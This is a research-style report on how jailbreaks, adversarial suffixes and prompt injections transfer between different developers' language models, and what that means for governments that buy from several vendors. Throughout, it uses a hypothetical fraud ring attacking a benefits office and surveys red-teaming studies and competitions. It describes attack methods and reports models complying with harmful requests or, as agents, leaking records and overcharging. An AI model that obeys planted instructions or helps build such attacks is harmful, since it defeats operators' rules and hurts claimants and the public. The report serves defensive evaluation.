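# Transfer of adversarial inputs across language models and the limits of diversity against attackers

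## How an attack reaches a government system that uses several vendors

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to respond to the text it receives. Public agencies use these models to summarise files, answer enquiries and help decide cases. An adversarial input is a piece of text, an image or a document that someone has built to make a model break its operator's rules or reach a wrong decision. An input built for one model sometimes also works on models from other companies, which researchers call transfer. The attacker develops the input on a source model and then tries it on target models.

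Transfer matters to any government that buys models from several firms and expects that no single attack will defeat them all. The developer that trains a model is often a different company from the vendor that sells it, or a system built around it, to the government. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, lists offers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on *Buy SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is GSA's new term for AI), and agencies obtain all four through resellers. An agency could therefore sign contracts with two vendors and receive the same developer's model from both, in which case an attack would not need to transfer between models.

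### A benefits office and a fraud ring

Suppose a benefits office uses language models to read claims. Each claim is a form with attached documents, such as payslips, a tenancy agreement and a doctor's letter. A model reads the bundle and either approves the claim or passes it to a caseworker. The office also runs a chat assistant for claimants. A fraud ring with a stock of stolen identities targets the office. It can submit thousands of claims and loses little when one is rejected, so it can tolerate many failures.

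The ring can attack the system in several ways. A member can type a jailbreak into the chat assistant, perhaps to learn which form entries trigger a fraud check. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. The ring can also use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in an attached document so that the model follows them when it should only be reading the document as evidence. Or it can submit a document that contains no instructions but whose wording shifts the model's judgement from doubtful to eligible.

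*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers these routes. According to the OECD's summary, it places direct and indirect prompt injection under generative AI, and evasion under predictive AI. In direct injection the attacker addresses the model, and in indirect injection the attack arrives in material the model processes. Evasion means altering an input to change how a model classifies it. The benefits office has to guard against both injection and evasion because it uses a generative model as a classifier. A filter that looks for planted commands will miss a payslip that is merely worded to persuade.

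Documents suit the ring better than chat because they scale. A universal attack is one input or template that works, with little change, on many requests or documents, so a ring that has one can put it in every claim. An adversarial suffix, a short string added to the end of an input to change a model's behaviour, can also be universal. Attackers find these suffixes by automated search.

An attack's effectiveness is usually stated as its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The figure means little unless the method of counting is also given. If a template succeeds on one try in ten, counting each try gives a rate of 10 per cent, while allowing ten tries and counting the template as successful if any of them works gives about 65 per cent. Transfer rates are also ambiguous. If the ring writes 100 templates, 40 work on the source model and 20 of those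 40 also work on the target, the transfer rate is 20 per cent if measured against all the templates and 50 per cent if measured against those that worked on the source.

### Three ways to use several models

The office could give each claim to one of several vendors' models, an arrangement this report calls a split caseload. The ring then has to defeat only one model. With three vendors and random assignment, a document that works on only one model reaches it a third of the time, so the ring must submit three times as many claims to get the same number of approvals. That is easy for someone with a stock of identities. Splitting the caseload still limits the damage, because a document that beats one vendor's model and does not transfer can corrupt only that vendor's share of the claims. But if the ring can tell which model will judge a claim, perhaps because assignment follows the claimant's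 region, it will send every claim to the weakest model and the split will no longer protect the office.

Under a majority vote, several models judge every claim and most must agree. With three models, the ring needs a document that beats two of them. If its documents beat each model 10 per cent of the time and the models fail independently, at least two fail on the same document 2.8 per cent of the time, or about once in 36 tries. But if the documents beat each model 90 per cent of the time, still independently, the majority approves the fraud 97 per cent of the time, which is worse than using one model. The vote helps the office only when the attack fails against each model more often than it succeeds.

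Unanimous approval is the strictest of the three rules, because a single model's objection sends the claim to a person. The ring needs one document that fools every model. If it has a 10 per cent chance of fooling each of three independent models, it will succeed on average once in a thousand tries. The burden falls on honest claimants and caseworkers. If each model wrongly objects to 5 per cent of honest claims, and the objections are independent, about 14 per cent of honest claims go to a caseworker. Independence makes the rule harder to beat but also increases these referrals, since overlapping objections would affect fewer claims.

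All of these figures assume that the models fail independently, and that is the assumption on which the case for several vendors depends.

### Two models and one document

Take the simplest case, in which two models read the same claim and both must approve it. A model fails when it approves a fraudulent claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the ring's document beats the first and the second model, and let ρ be the correlation between the two failures: 0 if one model's failure carries no information about the other's, 1 if they always fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the chance that both fail as

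joint failure = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The formula originally described two safeguards around one language model, but it holds for any two yes-or-no events, so it also applies to two vendors' models. The first term is the chance that both would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the covariance of the two failures, which equals their correlation times the product of their standard deviations. An event of probability p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)).

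If the ring's document beats each model 10 per cent of the time, the first term is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. The chance of beating both models is then 0.01 if their failures are independent and 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064 if ρ = 0.6. If each try is independent of the others, the average number of tries per success is one divided by that chance.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that a document beats both models | Average tries per success | Approvals from 1,000 fraudulent claims |
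|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 53 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 27 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 0.064 | 16 | 64 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 10 | 100 |

An attacker needs 10 tries to get a document past one model. Adding a second, independent model raises that to 100, but with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 between the models' failures, it rises only to about 16. Most of this loss occurs at low correlations, and ρ = 0.1 already removes nearly half of the 100 tries. Alotaibi and Ahmed are right that correlation shrinks the gain from a second component without eliminating it. At ρ = 0.6 the second model still stops 36 of every 100 documents that got past the first, whereas an independent one would stop 90. The value of ρ in practice has to be measured, but in their own tests the safeguards did not fail independently.

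The same correlation can mean different things for different pairs of models. If the ring fools one model 10 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent of the time, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.41. At that value, every document that fools the stronger model also fools the weaker one, so the weaker one adds nothing. A correlation of about 0.41 may therefore mean complete redundancy in this pair but only moderate overlap in another. In panels of more than two models, pairwise correlations do not determine the chance of fooling a majority. With three models that are each fooled 10 per cent of the time and ρ = 0.6 between every pair, that chance can be anywhere from 0.064 to 0.136. It reaches 0.136, which is worse than the 0.1 for a single model, when no document ever fools just one model.

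The number of tries measures only the effort needed for the first success. A ring that finds a working document by luck will reuse it, and if the document is a universal attack, the next thousand claims may take almost no extra effort. A low joint failure rate gives the office time, which is useful only if somebody notices the failed attempts and acts on them.

The formula describes two models that judge the same input in parallel, but an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack in response, isn't limited to that case. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easily confused. For the benefits office, the first is whether the ring can get a given kind of false claim past each model with a document made specially for that model. The second, which the formula covers, is whether one document gets past both models. The third is what the ring achieves when it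 works against the assembled system. The first can be high while the second is low, if each model can be fooled by a document that the other would catch. The first matters for a split caseload, because each claim meets only one model and the ring can tailor its documents. A vote or a unanimity rule depends on the second and, once the ring starts to adapt, on the third, which cannot be predicted from the first two.

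Feedback affects the third quantity a good deal. If the office's letters reveal which model objected, the ring could work on the two models separately, at about ten tries each. If the two successful passages can then sit in one document without spoiling each other, the ring needs about 20 tries, compared with 100 in the independent case. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work in which McKenzie and colleagues defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence.

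### What governments have bought, and why

USAi, a platform that GSA runs for US federal agencies, is the clearest official example of a multi-vendor arrangement. By late November 2026, its *API Documentation* listed 27 models from five developers: ten each from Anthropic and OpenAI, three each from Google and xAI, and one from Meta. The selection varied by agency. GSA launched the platform in August 2025 at no charge. According to MeriTalk's *GSA Begins Charging Agencies for USAi*, free use ended with a website update on 1 September 2026. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage, so an office that wanted three models to vote on each claim would pay for all three to read it.

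USAi lets a user or a programmer pick a model for a task, and does not itself combine models' answers by vote. GSA's reasons for offering it fit that design. At the launch, GSA said that agencies could identify the strengths and limitations of different systems before buying, and avoid duplicated effort. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) describes evaluating tools "from different vendors side by side". Dave Shive, GSA's chief information officer, told FedScoop that the agency had built a "model garden" because models have different strengths and weaknesses. According to the USAi site, one agreement also replaces separate contracts and security reviews, and agencies save on subscriptions. When charging began, GSA's case shifted towards saving time. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, argued that the platform saves agencies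 months of acquisition work.

These reasons do not include resistance to attack. The only security reason is compliance with FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services. FedRAMP is meant to protect the government's data from outsiders and does not address whether a claim form can mislead a model.

GSA's documentation for programmers makes any team that builds on USAi "fully responsible for security and safety". It advises teams to treat uploaded files as untrusted, to assume that neither cleaning the text nor formatting the prompt will prevent prompt injection, to require meaningful human review before consequential decisions, and to repeat their tests whenever they switch models. The need to retest is a reason not to treat models as interchangeable.

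The same documentation describes the content filtering on USAi, which directly affects ρ. OpenAI's and xAI's models run behind the same filter, supplied by Microsoft's Azure cloud, which includes protection against prompt injection. Google's, Anthropic's and Meta's models have only whatever safeguards their providers built in. If a benefits office paired an OpenAI model with an xAI model, the two would come from different developers but share a filter, so a document that got past the filter on its way to the first model would most likely get past it on its way to the second.

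The US military has a similar arrangement. Its platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the addition of OpenAI's and xAI's models on 31 August 2026. Officials had also promised Anthropic's Claude, but dropped it after the company refused to lift contractual limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The War Department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a federal judge ruled illegal in August 2026. The department says it uses several suppliers because it wants an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock and ensures long-term flexibility". It gave the same reason in May 2026 when it announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, adding that a "diverse suite" of AI would help to guard the nation "against any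 threat". Neither announcement mentions adversarial inputs, and the phrase "against any threat" is the closest either comes to discussing attacks.

Vendor lock-in is a problem, and the quarrel with Anthropic shows how quickly a supplier can drop out for reasons unrelated to technology. A second supplier keeps the service running when that happens, but it does not protect against a document that deceives both suppliers' models.

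Neither platform divides up cases for decision, but one American scheme does something close to this. *Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), describes a six-year trial, starting in January 2026, of technology-enabled checks that decide in advance whether Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, will pay for certain services. The trial aims to reduce fraud, waste and abuse. It covers six states, and Federal Budget IQ reports that CMS planned to choose one company for each assigned area. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), the companies combine AI tools with review by clinicians and earn a share of the savings. Because location determines which company reviews a request, a fraudulent provider would know whose system it faced and could choose where to operate accordingly.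 Federal Budget IQ also reports CMS as saying that federal law requires a health professional to review denials. That requirement protects patients from wrong refusals, but it does not guard against the wrong approvals a fraudster seeks.

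## Do jailbreaks found on one developer's model work on another's?

Some do, but how often depends on the type of jailbreak, the model that receives it and what the tester counts as a success. Most of the evidence concerns adversarial suffixes and jailbreaks in ordinary writing, meaning prompts that any fluent person could compose or changes of style such as putting a request into verse. Researchers have tested both mainly with requests that models should refuse, such as requests for help with weapons or malware. The results therefore apply most directly to the benefits office's chat assistant, and only by analogy to the model that reads claims.

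### Suffixes found by automated search

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, made the first strong claim that suffixes transfer between developers. Their search needs a model whose internal calculations the attacker can inspect, so they ran it on open models. They built two suffixes using the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, an open chat model trained on ChatGPT's answers, and a third using both Vicuna and Guanaco, another open family. They used 25 harmful requests in the search, then attached the suffixes to 388 test requests and sent the combined prompts to five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

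| What the attacker sent (success rate, per cent) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Four suffixes, success if any works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

An attacker with free models and some computing time could thus get a commercial chatbot to answer about a third of the requests it would normally refuse. The bottom row gives the highest rates, but it allows the attacker four tries at each request, using three suffixes separately and all three joined together. The attacker had even more tries against Google's PaLM-2. Because its answers varied, the researchers drew eight for each request and counted a success if any of them complied. A suffix that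 scores 36.1 per cent under that rule could score anywhere from about 5 to 36 per cent on a single draw, depending on how much the answers vary. The same four suffixes worked on nearly half the requests to one Claude model and one in fifty to the other, though both models came from the same developer.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, retested the claim on 13 open models. They repeated the search with three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used (the smaller Vicuna, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos) and made three suffixes from each set. They subtracted the success rate of the bare requests, so that a model that already answers harmful requests would not count as jailbroken. For each set, they reported the average of the three suffixes, whereas Zou and colleagues had often reported the best one. They also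 tested on the same 25 requests used in the search, which should favour the attack.

Transfer was inconsistent. The suffixes from two of the three sets had some effect on one outside model, MPT-7B-Chat, and those built only on Vicuna worked on the smaller Guanaco model. The suffixes did worst against models trained by preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between answers to teach a model which kind to prefer. Six of the 13 models had gone through such training for safety, and on three of them (Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling) the average gain from the suffixes was zero. The other seven had learned to refuse only by imitating examples of good answers, and most of them were easier to break, though OpenChat-3.5 also resisted.

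Meade and colleagues then built suffixes on the preference-trained models themselves, and those did not transfer reliably either, even between the two sizes of Llama 2. This is fairly weak evidence about transfer, because the suffixes often failed even on the models they were built on. Those built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised the success rate on that model by only 4 points on average. Zou and colleagues had reported an 84 per cent success rate on new requests for a suffix built on the 7-billion-parameter version. The two teams used different judges and models of different sizes, so the gap has no single clear cause.

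The retest does not refute the 2023 figures for commercial models. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, found little to GPT-4, and warned that OpenAI might have patched either model without announcing it. They found that the search seldom produces a transferable suffix, not that such suffixes are impossible. A fraud ring would therefore run the search many times, try each result on the target and keep the best, so the average over three runs understates what a patient attacker gets. But when three runs on a well-trained model average zero, the attacker has few working suffixes to choose from.

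### Written prompts and changes of style

A person can write a jailbreak prompt without an open model or an automated search. Such a prompt strictly has no source model, since its author may never have tuned it to any particular system. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending in a harmful request, and sent every poem once to 25 models from nine developers. The models complied 62 per cent of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 0 to 100 per cent.

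The twenty poems could overstate how well the attack works, because their writers were trying to succeed and the results table calls them the "top 20", which suggests they were chosen from a larger pool. The second test is less open to this objection. The team took 1,200 harmful requests from a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons and had a DeepSeek model rewrite each one as verse, using the same instruction every time. They then sent the original and verse versions to all the models.

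| Developer | Models | Hand-written poems: lowest and highest rate | Benchmark requests in prose | Same requests in verse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 85–95 | 9.9 | 72.0 |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 80–95 | 21.9 | 70.7 |
| Google | 3 | 75–100 | 8.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 2 | 70–90 | 6.3 | 62.2 |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 75 | 6.1 | 52.2 |
| Meta | 2 | 70 | 8.3 | 46.5 |
| xAI | 2 | 35–45 | 11.9 | 35.0 |
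| OpenAI | 5 | 0–65 | 1.8 | 8.7 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 10–45 | 2.1 | 5.2 |

Verse raised the rate for every developer, though the rate fell from 2.3 to 0.6 per cent for one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Rates differ far more between developers than between most developers' own models. OpenAI is the exception, as its three GPT-5 models each answered between none and two of the 20 poems, while its two open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) answered 10 and 13. Bisconti and colleagues write in their discussion that Claude models failed 45 to 55 per cent of the time, but their results show 10 to 45 per cent. *Adversarial versification in Portuguese*, a follow-up on verse prompts, noted in December 2025 that their study had not yet passed peer review.

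In September 2025, an independent researcher was writing software to generate artificial records of misbehaving AI agents for training monitors, and noticed that its main prompt could be turned into a reusable jailbreak template. After two or three hours of changes, the template worked reliably on one model. The researcher spent about three days checking it and found that it worked on three of the four frontier models of the time without being adjusted for each one. Every technique in it had already been published, but the researcher has not released the combination.

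The researcher later tested the template with 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks on 23 models from seven developers other than OpenAI. It succeeded on 84 to 100 per cent of the requests on each of the nine most vulnerable models, which came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot AI. It never succeeded on Anthropic's newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5.

HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, announced in 2025 that a single template got past all the major frontier models of the time. The company gains customers from alarming results, and its claim as stated doesn't include how often the template worked on each model.

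### Do written prompts transfer better than suffixes?

The studies so far suggest that written jailbreak prompts transfer better than suffixes, but the one direct comparison among them suggests the opposite. In their 2023 paper, Zou and colleagues also tried a short written instruction telling the model to begin by agreeing. It raised the attack success rate on GPT-4 from 8.0 to 13.1 per cent and had no effect on Claude or PaLM-2, so the suffixes did much better. That instruction was crude, however, and later writers have put more work into their prompts.

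In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak robustness, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared how well 13 attack methods transfer between models. They made prompts against four source models (DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) and tested them on three target models (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B). The best method succeeded on the targets 43 per cent of the time on average, the median method 23 per cent and the worst 4 per cent.

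The 2023 suffix method is not among the 13 ranked methods. Neither search-based methods nor written prompts consistently rank higher. The review places the best method in the same class as the 2023 suffixes because it also uses the model's numerical outputs to guide a search, though it works on whole prompts as well as short strings. The next two, at 36 and 32 per cent, depend on persuasion and on disguising the request as a different task, which is closer to ordinary writing. But a method that puts requests into cipher, without any search, reached only 4 per cent. Another, which searches through altered versions of ready-made templates, reached 8 per cent, so being readable is evidently not enough to make a prompt transfer.

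A government can learn little from the 43 per cent figure about the models it would buy. All three targets are open-weight models, and two of them share a developer with one of the sources, so the average includes some transfer within a family. When Xu and colleagues used the same method directly on closed models, it scored 0 per cent on OpenAI's o1-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, and 5 per cent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On GPT-3.5 and five open-weight models it scored above 90 per cent. The zeros may be partly due to limited access, since the method relies on signals that a closed model's operator can withhold.

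Three of the 13 methods succeeded more often on the target models than on the source models, for which the researchers had made the prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the source models being better defended, since a prompt that a well-defended model refuses may still work on a weaker one. The method with the highest ratio of target success to source success, 2.62, succeeded on the targets only 11 per cent of the time. Its ratio was high because it worked even less often on the sources, so a transfer ratio can mislead when reported without the underlying success rates.

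Even where written prompts transfer no more often, they can use far fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and be harder to detect. The best method in the review used about 444,000 tokens for each harmful goal in a test on Llama-3-8B, while a fixed formatting template used about 900 and still transferred 18 per cent of the time. Suffixes from the 2023 search usually look like gibberish, and several defences screen for unnatural text. A poem or a well-phrased letter in a claim file would not contain the gibberish these defences look for.

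### How the counting changes the figures

When there are tens of thousands of answers, another model usually decides whether each one counts as a success. Xu and colleagues compared several automated judges with human labels. The most elaborate, in which several models examine an answer from different angles, gave a success rate within 0.34 percentage points of the one from human labels. A model asked for a yes or no was off by 11.66 points, and Llama Guard, the classifier that Meade and colleagues used, was off by 8.33. Errors of that size could reorder much of the transfer ranking. The judges tended to make mistakes on answers that opened by agreeing and then gave nothing useful, and on harmful content inside fiction, which makes the poems hard to score.

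Bisconti and colleagues judged answers by a majority vote of three models, and people labelled 600 of the roughly 60,000 answers as a check. All three judges were also among the 25 models under test. The rubric counted "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request" as unsafe, so an answer could be counted as unsafe without containing anything dangerous. The team calls its rates of unsafe answers a probable lower bound, but in the same passage it cites evidence that model judges inflate such rates.

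The researcher with the reusable template used a stricter standard, counting only answers that the judge, an Anthropic model, scored as perfect for specificity and helpfulness. A biologist at SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risk, then reviewed a sample of the biology answers from Gemini and Grok and found some instructions incomplete or scientifically wrong, but also extensive, usable detail on particularly high-risk topics. A perfect score therefore did not guarantee a correct answer. The benefits office would not face this uncertainty, because a claim is either approved or not.

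Repeated tries matter as much as the judge. Xu and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of twelve questions and measured how much the outcome varied. The method with the highest average success across models was also the least stable. Its standard deviation averaged 0.44, and the maximum for a yes-or-no result is 0.5. Its prompts often had close to even odds of working, so an attacker who submits several will usually get one through.

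A success rate of zero should also be reported with the number of attempts. GPT-5 nano refused all 20 poems, but a model that failed 14 per cent of the time would still have a one in twenty chance of doing so. Anthropic's newer models resisted the template on all 179 requests, so by the same reasoning their true failure rate could be as high as about 1.7 per cent. That is a very good result, but it would not rule out dozens of successes for a fraud ring submitting thousands of claims.

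Kien Do of Trend Micro, which sells the scanner he used, reported in 2026 that every model his attack reached was at least partly vulnerable. The attack exploits a feature of some programming interfaces and requires direct access to them, so a claimant who can only submit a form could not use it. In 420 attempts on each model, the attack succeeded 66 times against Gemini 2.5 Flash and twice against GPT-4o mini, but his headline result counts both equally as vulnerable. Three other models never received the attack because the interface rejected it. Whether an interface does so can depend on who sells the model. OpenAI's own interface blocks the feature, while Microsoft's Azure accepted Do's requests for OpenAI models.

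Models rank differently when attacked with single messages than when attacked in conversations. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the security vendor Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) sent the same 2,006 prompts to each of 15 closed models, then attacked the models again over several turns, adapting to their replies. The success rate rose from 18 to 73 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro and from 3 to 25 per cent against GPT-5.4, but fell by 35 points against Amazon's Nova Lite. Because the conversations adapted to each model, they do not measure whether one attack transfers. The conversation results are the better guide to the office's chat assistant, while a claim form is more like a single prompt because it cannot reply to the model.

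The choice of models can change an average success rate by more than any of these factors. The poetry study's headline figure of 62 per cent is an average over 25 models. The hand-written poems succeeded 47 per cent of the time on the 15 models from the five developers whose models USAi lists, and 84.5 per cent of the time on the other ten.

### Beating many models and beating all of them

A jailbreak that works on most models may still fail on some, so an office that requires every model's approval is protected if even one model resists. The two most successful poems each worked on 21 of the 25 models, and the least successful worked on six. None worked on all 25, because GPT-5 nano refused every poem.

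The results by poem and by model also allow a rough estimate of ρ, the correlation between two models' failures. On average a poem beat 15.5 models. If each model's failures had fallen on the 20 poems at random, the number of models beaten would have had a standard deviation of about 1.9 across poems. The actual standard deviation was 4.1, because some poems beat nearly every model and others beat few. The excess corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.18 across all pairs of models. If a document beats each of two models 10 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.18 means that beating both takes about 38 tries on average, compared with 100 if their failures were independent. The estimate is loose because it rests on 20 poems and mixes pairs of models from one developer with pairs from two. It also reflects subject as well as style, since each poem asked for something different and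 some subjects may have been easier for the models to refuse.

Suppose an office had put Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 on a panel, and that answering a poem stood for approving a false claim. Of the 20 poems, Gemini failed on all 20, Claude on seven and GPT-5 on two. If the models had split the caseload equally, the attacker would have succeeded about 48 per cent of the time. Under a majority vote, between seven and nine poems would have passed, because Gemini would have approved every one and only one more approval would have been needed. If approval had to be unanimous, at most two would have passed, and perhaps none, depending on whether Claude failed on the same poems as GPT-5. GPT-5 alone would have approved two, so adding the two weaker models would have made the office more vulnerable under a split caseload or a majority vote.

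The same distinction applies to attack methods in Xu and colleagues' results for ten models. The method with the highest average success rate, 67 per cent, disguises the request as another task. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 69 per cent on o1-mini, but never on Qwen2.5-Max. A fixed formatting template averaged 55 per cent but succeeded at least 28 per cent of the time on every model. An attacker would prefer the disguise when cases are divided among the models. The template is more promising against a unanimity rule, because the chance of beating every model cannot exceed the chance of beating the most resistant one. These figures don't give the chance that one prompt beats every model, since the researchers ran each method separately against each model.

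An attacker can make a jailbreak more likely to transfer by combining techniques. When the researcher with the reusable template removed one component, its success on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by 98 percentage points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 47 per cent of the requests. Other components mattered for other models. The full template could therefore combine parts that defeated different developers' training without interfering with each other.

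### Which models resisted, and how repairs spread

Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent models resisted best in most of these tests. The suffixes almost never worked on Claude 2 in 2023. In the poetry study, the GPT-5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on at most 10 per cent of the hand-written poems, and in the Cisco tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 failed on fewer than 3 per cent of single prompts. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found no universal jailbreak for either company's latest models, but found hundreds for Google's and xAI's flagship models.

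Only some of a developer's releases have this protection, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest average failure rates among the ten models in the 2026 review, but the reusable template worked against it on all 179 requests. A government with a contract for Claude could be running a release with or without this protection. Settings also affect how well a model resists jailbreaks. Conley and Chang found that turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut its failure rate in conversation by 45 points. Reasoning also cut the template's success rate on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 from 99 to 24 per cent, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash the rate rose from 92 to 99 per cent.

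Developers can repair a shared flaw, but each does so on its own schedule. The researcher began reporting the template to the affected companies in September 2025. Some had no channel for such reports, and others attached overlapping restrictions that made it hard to coordinate between companies. Some fixed the problem, while others released new frontier models without addressing it. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to break in the autumn of 2025, but in later tests the template succeeded on only 11 per cent of requests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a later release than the DeepSeek model the researcher first tested, still answered more than 97 per cent.

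An office that splits its caseload among several vendors would remain exposed to such a template until every vendor had fixed its model. If claims needed unanimous approval, one fixed model that judged every claim would be enough to stop the template.

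## Two public competitions that tested attacks across models

In the jailbreak tests, small teams mostly wrote the attacks themselves and chose which models to try them on. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, has run two competitions with far more attackers. The organisers then took attacks that had beaten one model and tried them on others, so the results are direct evidence about transfer between different developers' models. The competitions are also closer to the case of the benefits office's claim reader, because many of the attacks were prompt injections and the models worked as agents. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as an email account or a payment system, so that it can act as well as answer.

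### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight developers in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 60,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded. In one scenario, the model was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and contestants had to make it reveal another patient's file. In another, it sold insulin, and contestants had to make it charge ten times the legal price.

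The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored the challenge alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models were among the targets. Contestants competed for $171,800 in prizes, and Gray Swan (2025) hid the models' names from them during the event. An automated judge scored each attempt, and experts from the institute could rule on appeals.

Contestants beat every model in every scenario, so the models differed only in how often they failed. Attacks typed directly to the model succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time, and instructions planted in other material succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time. For prohibited actions, the category nearest to approving a false claim, the figures were 4.2 and 36.8 per cent. The absolute values are hard to interpret because the same breakdown gives 12.7 per cent for all attacks together, whereas 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts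 would be 3.4 per cent. The team must have averaged or counted differently. Contestants also chose their own route, and may have planted instructions mainly where that looked promising. Even so, the nearly fivefold gap is a reason to worry more about the documents in a claim than about the chat assistant.

The team then built a test set of 4,700 attacks by filtering the winning submissions with a stricter judge and taking up to five for each pair of model and scenario. They ran these attacks on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of the scenarios. With ten attempts, most models did so in nearly all of them. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition.

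### What transferred between the 2025 models

The team measured transfer by trying the attacks recorded against each model on every other model, and showed the results in a grid. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou put the share of attacks that transferred between models at 15 to 50 per cent. Attacks worked best on the models they had originally beaten. Those that had beaten OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred especially well, and o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were especially vulnerable to attacks that had beaten other models.

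Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, probably because a developer reuses data and training methods. Attacks that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet often worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there was a similar link between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A government with two contracts therefore gets less protection if both supply versions of one developer's model than if they supply models from different developers. It still gets some protection, because the overlap was not complete.

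The result for o3 is harder to interpret because the organisers added that model late, when contestants already had attacks that worked on other models. Contestants may have reused some of these attacks on o3, and if so, those attacks would be expected to work on other models too. A grid of this kind records which model an attack beat, even if contestants made the attack for a different one.

A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. Failure rates differed greatly between o3-mini and o4-mini, which had similar abilities. Extra reasoning time helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet resist attacks slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. An agency that chose models by their general test scores would learn little about how they handle hostile documents.

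### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's second competition dealt only with planted instructions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reported in March 2026 that 464 people had made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 per cent of attempts. Every model failed at least once. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools such as email, agents that wrote code, and agents that operated a computer through its screen.

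Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its models performed best. Contestants again attacked models without knowing their names, and the models that failed more often had not attracted more attackers, so favouritism among contestants does not explain the ranking. Attacks succeeded in 0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent of about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates for the other two Claude models were 1.0 and 1.3 per cent. In the 37 scenarios left after the organisers excluded four pilots, contestants beat Gemini in all 37 and Opus in 13.

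A model's ability again predicted little about how often it failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score about 85 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, but Gemini failed almost twice as often in the competition. Across all the models, the correlation between GPQA Diamond score and failure rate was weak enough to be due to chance.

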